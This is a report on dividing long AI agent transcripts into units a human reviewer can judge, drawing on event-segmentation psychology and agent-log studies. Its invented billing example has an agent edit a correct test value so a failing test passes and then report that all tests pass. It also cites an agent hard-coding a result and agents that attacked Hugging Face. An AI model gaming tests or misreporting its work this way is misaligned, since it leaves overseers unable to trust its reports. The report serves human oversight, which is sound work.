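# How to divide long AI agent transcripts into units that a human reviewer can judge

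## Why must an agent's transcript be divided before a person can judge it?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by itself. It picks an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and picks the next action until it decides that it has finished. People now give agents programming jobs, research projects and security tests that take hours or days. Often, the person responsible for the result can find out what happened only by reading the agent's transcript, which can have hundreds or thousands of entries. A reviewer can't take in that much at once and has to read it in pieces, so someone must decide where each piece starts and stops.

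Papers on the subject use different words for the same thing, so this report defines its terms here. A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from the instruction to the final report. (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial".) The transcript is the written record of a run, which many papers call a "trajectory" or "trace". A step is one action by the agent together with the resulting observation, such as a command and its output. A unit is a stretch of consecutive steps that a reviewer judges as a whole. A boundary is the point where one unit ends and the next begins. Grain is the size of the units, from fine (a single step) to coarse (a whole phase of the work).

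### What a transcript contains

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a transcript typically contains the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls (requests to run a program, open a file or search the web) and the tools' outputs. Logs often contain other data too, such as the timestamps, error codes and counts of tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) listed in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). Some logs also include the reasoning that the model writes before it acts.

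A reviewer cannot count on having that reasoning. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of 43 developers' daily work with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both of which encrypt the reasoning text. A reviewer of those logs can see only what the agent did and what it told the user.

Message labels can also mislead. The harness, the software that runs the model and passes its tool calls along, inserts its own reminders and scheduled prompts under the "user" role. *TraceDance* (2026) reports that people wrote about 75% of the input messages in its Claude Code sessions and 31% in its sessions with OpenClaw, another agent.

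Software work also produces a much shorter record, the pull request, in which the agent proposes its changes to the code. It contains the changed lines, a description and any discussion. As Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLogs*, the pull request does not show which files the agent read first, which commands it ran, or how it responded when tests failed. To find that out, a reviewer has to read the transcript.

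### How long transcripts have become

Most agent sessions are short, but a few are very long. Zhu and colleagues gathered 4,265 sessions, each a continuous exchange in which the user may make several requests. In the median session, the agent took 15 steps that began with a tool's output rather than a new message from the user. The mean was 74, and 1% of sessions had more than 1,100. A later snapshot of the same project, SyFI's *TraceLab*, covers work up to July 2026 and has 665,453 steps in 8,058 sessions, or about 83 per session. Of these steps, 86% began with a tool's output.

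Other studies report counts of similar size, though they do not all count the same thing. Richards and colleagues found a mean of 45.6 tool calls per session on GitHub's cloud agent platform. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, sampled 13 million sessions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, which contained 761 million model calls, or about 59 per session. The Claude Code sessions in *TraceDance* averaged 52 tool calls and ended with about 62,000 tokens in the model's context, the text available to the model when it acts. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports means of 28 and 33 steps per run on two standard coding benchmarks, and the longest runs in its collection reached 200 steps.

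A patient person could read a session of median length in full, but the longest sessions are harder to read this way. They probably matter more to a reviewer than their number suggests, because failures tend to be long. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Majgaonkar and colleagues that failed coding runs are consistently longer than successful ones. In 72% to 81% of the failed runs, the agent had already identified the file that needed changing, and the extra steps repeated earlier work.

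Tests of what agents can do produce the longest transcripts. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analysed a single run in which an agent had to carry out a machine-learning research project and write the paper. The main agent produced 580 outputs and delegated work to 79 sub-agents, and the run came to about 13 million tokens. *Transect* describes a "human attention bottleneck": reviewers need expert knowledge and must connect events far apart in the transcript, and their time cannot grow as fast as the transcripts do.

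People may still have to judge a transcript in pieces when another model reads it for them. In the summer of 2026, three investigators had six days at OpenAI to work out how its agents had come to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators used AI analysts to search these for a small number of passages that a person could inspect, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. The passages they selected were hard to interpret without a lot of the surrounding text.

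### Three jobs for a reviewer

The best way to divide a transcript depends on what the reviewer has to decide, and "review" can mean at least three different jobs.

A person approves or rejects an action while the run is still going. The agent proposes an action, such as deleting a directory, and the harness pauses until the person says yes or no. The person is judging less than a full step, because the action has produced no observation yet, and there is no later part of the transcript to consult. The proposed action already marks the boundary of the unit, but someone must still decide how much of the earlier transcript to show with it, and the agent waits while the person reads. In the research run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed, a human operator was on call by chat and sent 57 messages, many of them to sort out permissions.

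Failure attribution starts from a known failure and works backwards to find where the run went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) looks for the decisive step that introduced the failure, which may be one early decision among dozens or hundreds of steps. The paper describes tracing this step by hand as prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) looks for the point at which the failure became inevitable. That point may come later, because an agent can make a mistake and still have time to undo it. Two careful reviewers could therefore choose different steps if each used a different one of these definitions.

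Most work on judging agent transcripts uses models as the judges. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes a benchmark named Who&When that tried three strategies for the same task: reading the whole transcript at once, going through it step by step, and repeatedly halving it. Even frontier models did very poorly at identifying the exact step at fault. Longer transcripts appear to make the task harder. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), accuracy tended to fall as transcripts grew, but it rose when a filter first picked out suspicious places and passed them on with their local context (by 7.7 percentage points on average for identifying the right step). People may well search better in well-chosen pieces too, but these results are about models and do not establish that.

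A reviewer may also have to judge the whole run, deciding whether the agent did what the user wanted by acceptable means. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Trace grading* describes giving scores or labels to the entire log of decisions, tool calls and reasoning. Looking only at the end is risky. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that closes with "Your flight has been booked", when success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. If the agent's methods matter, the reviewer also needs to check how it reached the result. The AI Security Institute notes that agents with similar pass rates can differ in how readily they misreport progress or take disruptive actions. The reviewer therefore needs to cover the run from the first step to the last, in units large enough to make finishing it practical.

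Dubois and colleagues sort the questions people ask about logs into three levels: the single message, the whole transcript, and patterns across many transcripts. Nearly all the units discussed from here on are larger than a message and smaller than a transcript, and their scheme has no level for these.

### An invented run of 240 steps

In an invented example that later sections return to, a user sends a coding agent one message asking it to fix a bug in some billing software. The agent then works through 240 steps without another message from the user.

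| Steps | Phase | Key event |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Reading the code | |
| 41–90 | Reproducing the bug | Step 52: the agent notes that a test's expected value is correct |
| 91–162 | Patching | |
| 163–200 | Handling a test failure | Step 163: a long error trace arrives. Step 166: the agent changes that expected value so that the test passes |
| 201–240 | Final checks and report | Step 240: the agent reports that all tests pass |

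A run of this length is unusual in everyday use. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 99% of requests took 86 or fewer tool-started steps. But it is small compared with the research run in *Transect*. Tool-started steps that lengthened the model's context in Zhu and colleagues' data added about 1,750 tokens each on average, so 240 of them would add roughly 420,000 tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 300,000 words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about twenty hours, and longer if they included error traces, which are slower to read than prose.

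Suppose a reviewer sees only step 166, in which an agent changes the expected value in a test and the test passes. The expected value is the answer that the code has to produce, and programmers often have good reason to change it, because a program's tests have to change when its intended behavior does. If the reviewer also sees the error in step 163, the edit may look even better, because the agent appears to have dealt with the error.

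At step 52, the agent had already looked at this value and found it correct. Nothing in the 113 steps between gave it a reason to doubt that. So the test was right, the patched code was wrong, and the agent altered the test to make the failure go away. A reviewer who sees both steps together has little reason to dispute this.

The closing report makes things worse because it is accurate. All tests do pass at step 240, and anyone who reruns the project's tests will get the same result. The pull request would show the altered value as one changed line and omit the note from step 52. Real agents have done comparable things. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes a case in which DeepSeek V3 tried to reproduce a paper's results, failed to render the document it needed, and answered with a hard-coded value.

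Dubois and colleagues sensibly recommend reading the turns around a suspicious moment, such as five on either side. Around step 166, that window runs from step 161 to step 171, which includes the error trace but not step 52, more than a hundred steps earlier.

### Where to cut, and how large to make the pieces

Whoever prepares this transcript for a reviewer has two choices to make, and the first is where to put the boundaries. They could go where a person following the run would say one activity ended and another began, which is roughly how the table divides the run into phases. They could also follow a fixed rule, such as a boundary after every 40 steps, but then the error trace at step 163 would share a unit with the last two steps of patching. A third option is to put them where a language model gave the next entry a low probability or had no clear prediction for it. This method would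 probably put a boundary at the error trace, but it might not put one at the inconspicuous edit three steps later.

The other choice is how large to make each unit, and existing practice gives no settled answer. *AgentPProf* (2026) draws on 405 coding runs in which people had marked 2,948 stages across 20,866 operations, about seven operations to a stage. In the research run in *Transect*, a model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs, and merging neighbours with the same label gave 129 phases averaging four or five outputs each. The phases of the invented run average 48 steps. A single unit containing both step 52 and step 166 would be at least 115 steps long, nearly half the run, and a reviewer reading that much at once may well miss both.

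Pilditch and colleagues list the unit of analysis among the decisions that can lead two analysts to different findings from the same transcript, even when both analyses are defensible. Much of the evidence on how to make those decisions comes from people who watched, read or inspected something other than an agent's transcript, so how far it applies to agent transcripts has to be argued case by case.

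## Where do people perceive boundaries in what they watch or read?

Psychologists usually study how people divide activity into parts with a method that Newtson introduced in 1973. Viewers watch a film of an everyday activity, such as making a bed, and press a key whenever one unit of activity seems to end and another begins. The experimenter does not say what a unit is. No key press is right or wrong, because researchers have no agreed definition of an event, as Yates, Sherman and Yousif (2023) point out in *More than a moment*. In practice, researchers treat a moment when many viewers press the key as a boundary.

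### How far viewers agree

Viewers could press at any instant to mark a boundary in a film, but Hard, Recchia and Tversky (2011), in *The Shape of Action*, describe the presses as remarkably consistent, both between viewers and when the same viewer watches a film again. The stretch between two presses usually matches a finished goal or an action on an object, such as rinsing a dish.

Measuring this agreement takes some care, because two people rarely press at exactly the same moment and some people press far more often than others. Pauly and Schwan (2025), in *Dynamic data visualizations as events*, use a common method. They cut the film into one-second bins and record whether a given viewer pressed in each bin and what share of the other viewers did. They then correlate the two series. The number of presses limits how high or low this correlation can go, so they rescale it:

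agreement = (r_obs − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

Here r_obs is the observed correlation, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest correlations possible with that number of presses. If a viewer's correlation could range from −0.2 to 0.7 and is 0.4, the score is 0.67. A score of 1 means the viewer matched the group as closely as that number of presses allows.

Viewers agree on some boundaries more than others. Lee and Chen (2024), in *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts*, had 15 or 16 observers mark the boundaries in each of ten short films, then sorted the boundaries into weak, moderate and strong by how many observers had marked them. They used ratings from four other people to check that widely shared boundaries also felt stronger. Boundaries therefore vary in strength, and whoever divides a transcript could keep only the strong ones.

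The method works for speech as well as film. In *Moment-by-moment tracking of naturalistic learning and its underlying hippocampo-cortical interactions*, 205 people listened to a story twice, pressing the space bar each time they heard an event boundary. They agreed on the boundaries about as much as people had in earlier studies.

### Small units inside large ones

Experimenters can also ask for units of a particular size, typically by having the same viewers mark the largest units that seem natural and meaningful on one viewing and the smallest on another. *Dynamic prediction during perception of everyday events* (Eisenberg, Zacks and Flores, 2018) gives the example of making toast, a large unit in which a typical viewer might mark three small ones: opening the bread bag, loading the toaster and switching it on.

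The boundaries of large units tend to coincide with boundaries of small ones, so the small units tend to fit inside the large ones. For example, people who divide making a bed into putting on the bottom sheet, the top sheet and the pillowcases will, when dividing it more finely, split the first step into spreading the sheet, tucking in the corners and smoothing it. If the same holds for transcripts, a reviewer could open a large unit and find only whole small units inside it.

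The instructions themselves may create this pattern, since a viewer who has to mark large units and then small ones may look for a hierarchy they would not otherwise think of. Hard and colleagues tested this by measuring attention before they mentioned units. They turned four films into slideshows, using one frame from each second of film. Forty students, ten per slideshow, clicked through at their own pace, knowing only that they would have to recall the actions. Afterwards, the students marked boundaries in the film version at three or more levels of detail.

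The students had looked longest at the slides that fell on boundaries, and longer at the boundaries of large units than at those of small ones. This suggests that people follow units of several sizes at once without being told to. But the picture also changed most between slides at these points, so the students may have looked longer partly because there was more to take in. Viewers still spent longer on the boundary slides when Hard and colleagues scrambled the order, so some of what marks a boundary is visible without the surrounding story.

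### Event segmentation theory

The leading explanation of these boundaries is event segmentation theory, which Zacks, Speer, Swallow, Braver and Reynolds published in 2007. According to the theory, a viewer keeps a working picture of what is going on now, called an event model, and uses it to predict what comes next. The viewer builds this model partly from general knowledge of how similar activities usually go.

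Eisenberg and colleagues illustrate the theory with someone preparing for a party. While the actor sets plates around the table, a viewer can easily predict the next step, because another plate will probably go in front of the next chair. After the last plate, the actor could do many things, and the viewer fails to predict that the actor will start blowing up balloons. The gap between what the viewer predicted and what happened is called prediction error. According to the theory, a sudden rise in this error is the signal to replace the event model. The viewer then takes in more of the scene, builds a new model around the balloons, and experiences the change as a boundary. The viewer's predictions improve again until the actor finishes with the balloons.

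Several older experiments support this account. Zacks, Kurby, Eisenberg and Haroutunian paused films of activities such as washing a car and asked viewers what would happen five seconds later. Viewers predicted less accurately when a boundary fell within those five seconds. In studies of reading, people slowed down at boundaries and rated the text there as less predictable. When Pettijohn and Radvansky edited a text so that readers could see a change coming, readers no longer slowed down.

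All of these results also fit a different theory, in which people perceive boundaries when they are uncertain what will come next, rather than when their predictions fail. The viewer becomes uncertain after the last plate, before any balloons appear, whereas the prediction error arises only when they do. A viewer who predicts badly across a boundary may have made a wrong prediction or had no firm prediction, and the paused films cannot distinguish these cases. The difference matters for dividing a transcript because uncertainty and error can peak at different steps.

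### Three measures of surprise

Researchers who use language models can put numbers on these ideas. A language model assigns a probability to each thing that might come next. Surprisal measures how improbable the actual outcome was:

surprisal(x) = −log₂ P(x)

P(x) is the probability that the model assigned to outcome x beforehand. Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An outcome with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability one quarter has a surprisal of 2 bits.

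Entropy measures how unsure the model was before anything happened:

entropy = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

*Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan*, a study of reading, describes entropy as the average surprisal of all possible continuations. Entropy is low when the model strongly favors one or a few outcomes.

Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation changes beliefs about what is going on:

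Bayesian surprise = Σ P(h | x) log₂ [P(h | x) / P(h)]

The sum runs over all hypotheses h, where P(h) is the probability of h before the observation and P(h | x) is its probability afterwards. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of beliefs. *Novelty or Surprise?* credits Itti and Baldi with using it as a theory of surprise. Some researchers compute the divergence in the other direction, from the old beliefs to the new ones, as in *Neural surprise in somatosensory Bayesian learning*, which usually gives a somewhat different number.

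An invented example shows how the measures differ. Suppose an observer following a coding agent thinks there is a 75% chance that it is still patching the code and a 25% chance that it has moved on to final checks. The next step will be a file edit, a run of the full test suite, or a directory listing. An agent that is still patching would take these steps with probabilities of 0.65, 0.10 and 0.25, and an agent doing final checks would take them with probabilities of 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25. Weighted by the observer's beliefs, the overall probabilities are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy is 1.5 bits whichever step comes next.

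| What the agent does | Probability beforehand | Surprisal | Belief afterwards that it is still patching | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a file | 0.50 | 1 bit | 97.5% | 0.29 bits |
| Runs the full test suite | 0.25 | 2 bits | 30% | 0.64 bits |
| Lists a directory | 0.25 | 2 bits | 75% | 0 bits |

The test run and the directory listing have the same surprisal, but only the test run changes the observer's beliefs. It suggests that the agent has moved on to the next phase, whereas an agent is equally likely to list a directory in either phase. Transcripts contain many details like the listing, such as randomly generated file names, which are almost impossible to predict but reveal nothing about the agent's purpose.

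### Surprise in stories and sport

Experiments with spoken stories have found the same difference. In *Event Segmentation In Story Listening Using Deep Language Models* (2022), Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to mark boundaries while listening to three stories. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to compute the probabilities of the next word at each point in the stories. They then calculated Bayesian surprise from those probabilities, without an explicit list of hypotheses like the one in the table. The published paper, *Bayesian Surprise Predicts Human Event Segmentation in Story Listening* (2023), reports that boundaries were associated with brief rises in Bayesian surprise but not with surprisal.

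This probably happens because a word's surprisal depends heavily on word choice. A storyteller can use an odd adjective in the middle of a scene or open a new scene with an ordinary phrase. Kumar and colleagues also computed entropy, but their 2022 abstract gives a preliminary result only for the divergence, so it gives no reason to rule entropy out. GPT-2 is also far weaker than current models, whose surprisal may follow the plot more closely.

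As with the stories, basketball fans seem to divide a game where their beliefs about the larger situation change. *Behavioral, Physiological, and Neural Signatures of Surprise during Naturalistic Sports Viewing* (2021) used basketball statistics to estimate how much each moment of a game changed expectations about which team would win. Viewers tended to perceive boundaries where these expectations shifted.

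### Error against uncertainty in films

Error and uncertainty usually rise together in everyday activity, so separating them takes a lot of film. *Modeling human activity comprehension at human scale* (Nguyen, Bezdek and colleagues, 2024) used films of five actors making breakfast, exercising, cleaning a room or grooming themselves in a bathroom. Each film lasts about ten minutes and contains six or seven scripted actions. For each third of a second of film, the researchers reduced the actor's posture and movement, and the identity of nearby objects, to 30 numbers, then built a computer model to predict the next set.

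The model has a library of small neural networks, each of which learns one type of event. Only one network is active at a time, and it makes the predictions. In the error-driven version, the model checks whether to switch to another network when the prediction error rises well above the active network's average. The uncertainty-driven version runs this check when uncertainty rises well above its average. Only a switch counts as a boundary, so a spike in error or uncertainty doesn't create one if the active network still fits best.

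Nguyen and colleagues measured error as the straight-line distance between the predicted and observed numbers. To measure uncertainty, they made each prediction 32 times with the active network, randomly switching off different parts of it each time, and calculated how much the 32 predictions varied. If a network has learned an activity well, its predictions should hardly change when a few parts are switched off.

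The researchers trained the models on 108 films, about 18 hours in total, showing each film once and giving no information about where people perceive boundaries. They tested the models on another 20 films, totaling 3 hours and 39 minutes. For each of these films, they collected 30 sets of boundary marks from online participants at each grain. They compared the models with the fine-grained marks, which provided more boundaries, and tuned each version to produce about as many boundaries as a typical person. The comparison therefore tests whether the models put boundaries in the right places, but provides little evidence about whether they would find the right number without this tuning.

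The uncertainty-driven version scored 0.46 and the error-driven version 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the typical agreement between people and randomly shuffled boundaries and 1 is the typical agreement between one person and the rest of the group. A third version, which compared all the networks at every moment rather than only when a signal triggered the comparison, scored 0.44, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the uncertainty-driven version.

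The uncertainty-driven version's advantage over the error-driven one looks solid. It remained when the researchers swapped the two versions' tuned settings, and the uncertainty-driven version was also better at grouping different performances of the same action. But Nguyen and colleagues write that their models "still did not correspond well to human segmentation". The uncertainty-driven version also produced boundaries in bursts, with about 15% coming less than a second after the one before. Anyone using such a method to divide a transcript would have to merge these bursts, or the reviewer would get many tiny units in a row.

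Uncertainty in this experiment is also narrower than entropy. The variation among the 32 predictions reflects what the network has not learned, and the researchers assumed that the randomness of the activity stayed constant. A language model's entropy includes both kinds of uncertainty. It can be high because the model has not learned the subject, or because several continuations would be equally good, as when an agent could sensibly open any of five files. The 2024 result is therefore only indirect evidence that boundaries placed by entropy would match the ones people perceive in a transcript.

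### How much the two signals explain together

A follow-up study suggests that people use both uncertainty and error. In *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain*, Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues (2026) converted the boundaries that the two models and 30 human viewers placed in four of the films, about 41 minutes in total, into smooth curves that rise where boundaries cluster. They then predicted the human curve from the two model curves together. The model curves were correlated with each other (mean about 0.5), but each improved the prediction when the other was already included. Uncertainty contributed more (a t-statistic of 14.32, against 5.14 for error).

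Together the two signals explained about 20% of the variance in the human curve. No model could explain all of it, because people do not fully agree with one another and a model cannot predict their disagreements. The paper estimates the most a model could explain at 36%, which is the square of 0.6, the approximate reliability of human boundary marking. The 0.6 is a typical value for such tasks and was not measured on these four films. If the estimate is roughly right, the two signals account for a little over half of what any model could explain.

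The paper's discussion puts the unexplained remainder at approximately 16% of the explainable variance, which could mislead a reader. The 16 comes from subtracting 20 from 36, so it means 16 percentage points of the total variance. The remainder is about 44% of the explainable variance, which leaves much more room for other causes.

The study also recorded brain activity in 45 other people as they watched the films. Activity patterns changed around both kinds of model boundary, in partly different regions and with different timing. This fits with there being two mechanisms, but the signals overlap, which makes it hard to attribute a given change to one of them.

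### Boundaries that people see coming

Some boundaries involve little or no surprise. People who walk through their own front door expect to find the hallway, yet walking through a doorway is a standard way to produce a boundary in the laboratory. In *Generating event boundaries in memory without prediction error*, Shim, Mugisho and colleagues tested whether a boundary needs a prediction error.

In one experiment, people viewed a series of unrelated pictures in segments of five to seven and judged whether each picture had already appeared in the current segment. In one condition, a clock hand moved around a dial to show exactly how many pictures remained in the segment. In the other, the hand appeared only when a new segment began. Afterwards, people had to say which of two pictures had come first, which is usually harder when a boundary separates them. A boundary made this harder by about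 the same amount in both conditions, even though only the first showed people exactly when the boundary would come.

Shim and colleagues propose that a boundary forms when earlier information stops being useful and people drop it from working memory. In a second experiment, two groups saw the same sequences of pictures, in segments of six. One group again looked for repeats within each segment. The other group judged whether each picture matched the one two places earlier, so the segments were irrelevant to its task. Only the first group showed the boundary effect. These experiments measured memory for order instead of key presses, so they do not directly show that people would have marked a boundary at those points.

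In *Neural Activity Differentiates Novel and Learned Event Boundaries* (Ezzyat and Clements, 2024), participants first saw a sequence of 1,400 abstract images that tended to stay within one group of images for a while before moving to another, without any signal of the change. When they later marked the natural breaks in a similar sequence, they chose moves between groups more often than moves within a group. This held for both moves they had seen during learning and new ones that the original sequence had never allowed. An earlier experiment of this type, which Shim and colleagues cite, made moves between groups exactly as probable as moves within them, so the surprisal of the next image could not have revealed the boundaries. People still treated the groups as separate events.

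People often perceive a boundary where something unexpected happens. They also perceive one where they are unsure what will come next, and where one activity gives way to another as they expected. In the stories, a change in beliefs about the situation was a better guide to boundaries than the improbability of a single word.

### From films to agent transcripts

These experiments mostly used films of household activities, along with stories, basketball games and sequences of pictures. None used software logs or agent transcripts. Pauly and Schwan came closest to technical material. They showed 80 people 15 animated maps, each a minute long, on which regions changed color to show the density of radio signals on a fictional planet. The maps had no actors or moving objects, and viewers had no prior knowledge of how such data usually change. Viewers still agreed on the boundaries more than chance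 would predict.

Agreement on the maps also depended on what viewers had been told. In a second experiment, the maps showed rising or falling numbers of a fictional insect, which the instructions described as either endangered or invasive. Viewers agreed more when the description suited the trend, but only if the color scale made the trend easy to see. A third experiment partly replicated this result. Reviewers of agent transcripts also start from a description, the task instruction, which may similarly influence where they perceive boundaries.

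Experts also agreed more about the boundaries in scenes from their own field than in less familiar scenes, according to work by Newberry and colleagues that Pauly and Schwan cite. Experienced programmers may therefore agree fairly well about the boundaries in a coding run, and less about those in a run from a field they do not know. People marked stages in the 405 coding runs of *AgentPProf*, so readers can divide such material, but the number of stages does not show whether another reader would put the boundaries in the same places.

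Reading a transcript also differs from watching a film in ways that could shift the boundaries. A film plays at a fixed speed, while a reader can slow down, skip ahead or go back. Viewers of the slideshows that Hard and colleagues used could set their own pace, as readers do, but could not go back. The observers in Lee and Chen's study had already seen each film once and could replay it as often as they liked, and many of them still chose the same points. People can therefore agree on boundaries even when they are not watching something for the first time. A transcript also lacks the bodily movement that peaks at boundaries in films, and its most visible changes, such as a sudden page of error text, may have little to do with a change of purpose.

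In the invented billing run, a reader would probably perceive boundaries near steps 41, 91, 163 and 201, where the agent's immediate goal changes. An unexpected error trace appears at step 163, while the other three boundaries mark the end of a piece of work and may surprise nobody. Most readers would probably pass over the edit at step 166 without perceiving a boundary, because the agent is already dealing with a failed test and changing a test's expected value looks like part of that work. If the proposal by Shim and colleagues applies here, many readers would also no longer have the note from step 52 in mind by then, since it belonged to an earlier piece of work that seemed finished. A reader asked to find out why the tests pass would have more reason to remember it.

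## Do well-placed boundaries improve memory and judgement?

Marking boundaries in a transcript might help a reader who has forgotten step 52 by the time the agent edits the test. Psychologists have tried this with films and assembly instructions but not with agent transcripts, so all the evidence comes from other material.

*Effects of cues to event segmentation on subsequent memory* (Gold, Zacks and Flores, 2017) reviews earlier studies in which viewers whose boundaries agreed closely with other viewers' also remembered more of the film. These studies give some reason to expect that well-placed boundaries improve memory, but an attentive viewer may mark sensible boundaries and remember well without one causing the other. To find out whether the boundaries themselves help, an experimenter has to change them.

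### Cues in the right and the wrong places

Gold and colleagues used three films, each about six minutes long, of one person making breakfast, setting up for a party or planting window boxes. As boundaries, they used the points where marks from 208 earlier viewers, who had marked large units, clustered most. These came every 17 to 27 seconds on average, depending on the film. At each boundary the film slowed down and froze for a second, a bell rang, and a red arrow pointed at the object in use. A second version of each film had the same cues halfway between boundaries, and a third had none. After a film with cues, viewers also saw a slideshow of the frozen frames.

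The first experiment had 58 adults aged 18 to 25 and 40 adults aged 65 to 85. Each person watched one film in each version and then described everything they could remember. The researchers scored these descriptions against a list of the actor's actions. The second experiment, with 80 people, made the three versions more alike by dropping the arrows and giving viewers of the film without cues a review too, in the form of a sped-up replay.

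| Where the cues were | All details, first experiment | All details, second experiment | Details at boundaries, first experiment | Details at boundaries, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At boundaries | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| In the middle of events | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| No cues | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The figures are the share of details that people recalled. In both experiments, younger and older people recalled more with cues at boundaries than with no cues. The overall gain was only three or four percentage points, but for details at the boundaries it was ten points in the first experiment and eight in the second. Recall did not clearly improve for details that had no cue in any version.

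The slideshow gave viewers a second look at the moments they then remembered better, which may explain some of the improvement. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because people who saw cues in the middle of events also got a second look at those moments, and their recall of them did not clearly improve. So a cue seems to help recall more at a boundary than elsewhere.

Misplaced cues did not damage memory for the boundaries, although Gold and colleagues had expected them to. In both experiments, overall recall with misplaced cues fell between recall with well-placed cues and recall with no cues, without differing reliably from either. The difference between well-placed and misplaced cues had a p-value of 0.09 in each experiment, and two such results in the same direction are stronger evidence than one. Misplaced cues also improved recall of boundary details compared with no cues in the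 first experiment, but the second did not clearly replicate this.

Results were less consistent on a recognition test, in which viewers picked which of two stills came from the film they had seen. In the first experiment, they scored 0.80 with cues at boundaries, 0.81 with misplaced cues and 0.77 with no cues, so cues helped but their position made no difference. In the second experiment, cues had no reliable effect on recognition.

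Gold and colleagues suggest that a pause at any point gives viewers a chance to take stock. They didn't test pauses at random points or pauses that viewers chose, so it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from pausing and how much from pausing in the right place.

### Breaks that did harm

Misplaced interruptions did far more damage in an older experiment with a longer and more complicated story. Boltz (1992), in *Temporal Accent Structure and the Remembering of Filmed Narratives*, showed 100 students one of two 40- to 45-minute episodes of a television spy series. The episodes had zero, three or six commercial breaks, each at least two minutes long. In some versions the breaks came at major plot turns, which 12 other viewers had identified beforehand, and in others they interrupted the activity in a scene.

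Afterwards the students wrote down the story. They also saw pairs of short clips and judged which had come first, where guessing would give a 50% error rate.

| Commercial breaks | Recall of the parts of the story next to major boundaries | Errors about which clip came first |
|---|---|---|
| Six, at boundaries | 96% | 19% |
| Three, at boundaries | 92% | 23% |
| None | 60% | 35% |
| Three, between boundaries | 46% | 40% |
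| Six, between boundaries | 37% | 47% |

Extra breaks in a story improved students' recall when placed at boundaries and reduced it when placed elsewhere. Students with well-placed breaks also remembered the rest of the story better, including parts with no break nearby.

Boltz also counted false details in what the students wrote. Students averaged 1.75 false details each with misplaced breaks, 1.31 with no breaks and 0.375 with well-placed ones. Almost half of these errors were about which character had done something, and 29% were about why. Knowing who did what and why is closer to what an agent's reviewer needs to get right than listing remembered actions.

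When Boltz asked the students where the breaks had been, those with misplaced breaks mostly pointed, wrongly, to boundaries between parts of the story. If transcript reviewers are similar, asking them whether a division was disruptive may not reveal a bad one.

Only ten people watched each version of each film, and both films came from the same series. The differences are so large that they are unlikely to be due to chance, but their size could depend heavily on these films, which had several subplots and obvious scene changes. Boltz expected that any break might be harmful in a story set entirely in one place.

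Gold and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zacks and Tversky taught people to assemble a tenor saxophone, either from a plain video or from a display that divided the task where experts had marked boundaries. According to Gold and colleagues, displays with good boundaries helped people learn and remember, while displays with bad boundaries made them do worse than the plain video. In the abstract of the original paper, *Structuring Information Interfaces for Procedural Learning* (2003), Zacks and Tversky report more cautiously that their design principles were "partially supported" and were not enough by themselves to produce a usable display.

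*IBES* (Mura, Petersen and colleagues, 2013) reviews other work with similar results. Pauses at boundaries made instructional videos less demanding to follow, while pauses between boundaries tended to hurt performance.

Misplaced cues may have done no harm in the films that Gold and colleagues used because the interruptions were short and the activities were familiar. A one-second freeze with a bell probably leaves the viewer's event model intact, whereas two minutes of advertisements give the viewer other things to think about. Most people also know how breakfast is made and can follow a film of it from any point, but a spy plot is harder to follow after a break.

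A heading between two steps would interrupt a reviewer more like the bell, while a screen that shows one unit and requires a verdict before loading the next would be more like the commercial break. A badly placed boundary would probably do more harm on that kind of screen. A long coding run is also more like the spy plot than like breakfast, at least to a reviewer who doesn't know the project.

### Finer units and more confident observers

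Remembering what an agent did is only part of judging it. The US Army had a similar problem in 1977 with trainees, many of whose tasks were hard to score with an objective test. It relied on observers' ratings instead and wanted to know what made an observer accurate. *Task and Observer Skill Factors in Accuracy of Assessment of Performance* (Newtson, 1977) reports on twelve experiments for the Army and summarizes two earlier ones from 1973.

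In the first of the 1973 experiments, Newtson told some viewers to mark small units and others to mark large ones. Those who marked small units were more confident in their judgements of the person on film and made finer distinctions. They were also more inclined to attribute the person's behavior to character rather than circumstances.

Newtson took this to mean that they had more information. But the experiment, as the report describes it, had no correct answer to compare the judgements with. Someone who watches more closely may have better grounds for confidence, or may only feel better informed. The preference for explanations based on character is a particular worry with agents, because a reviewer who goes through a run step by step could become surer that the agent is careless or dishonest when a confusing instruction or a broken tool caused the problem.

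There is better evidence that fine units help memory. *Memorial consequences of variation in behavior perception* (Lassiter, Stone and Rogers, 1988) found that people who marked fine units remembered more details of what an actor did than people who marked units that felt natural, who in turn remembered more than people who marked large units. In a second study, people who marked fine units still remembered more of the action than people who marked large ones, even after receiving misleading information about the film. However, people in that study who marked large units were better at remembering details unrelated to the action.

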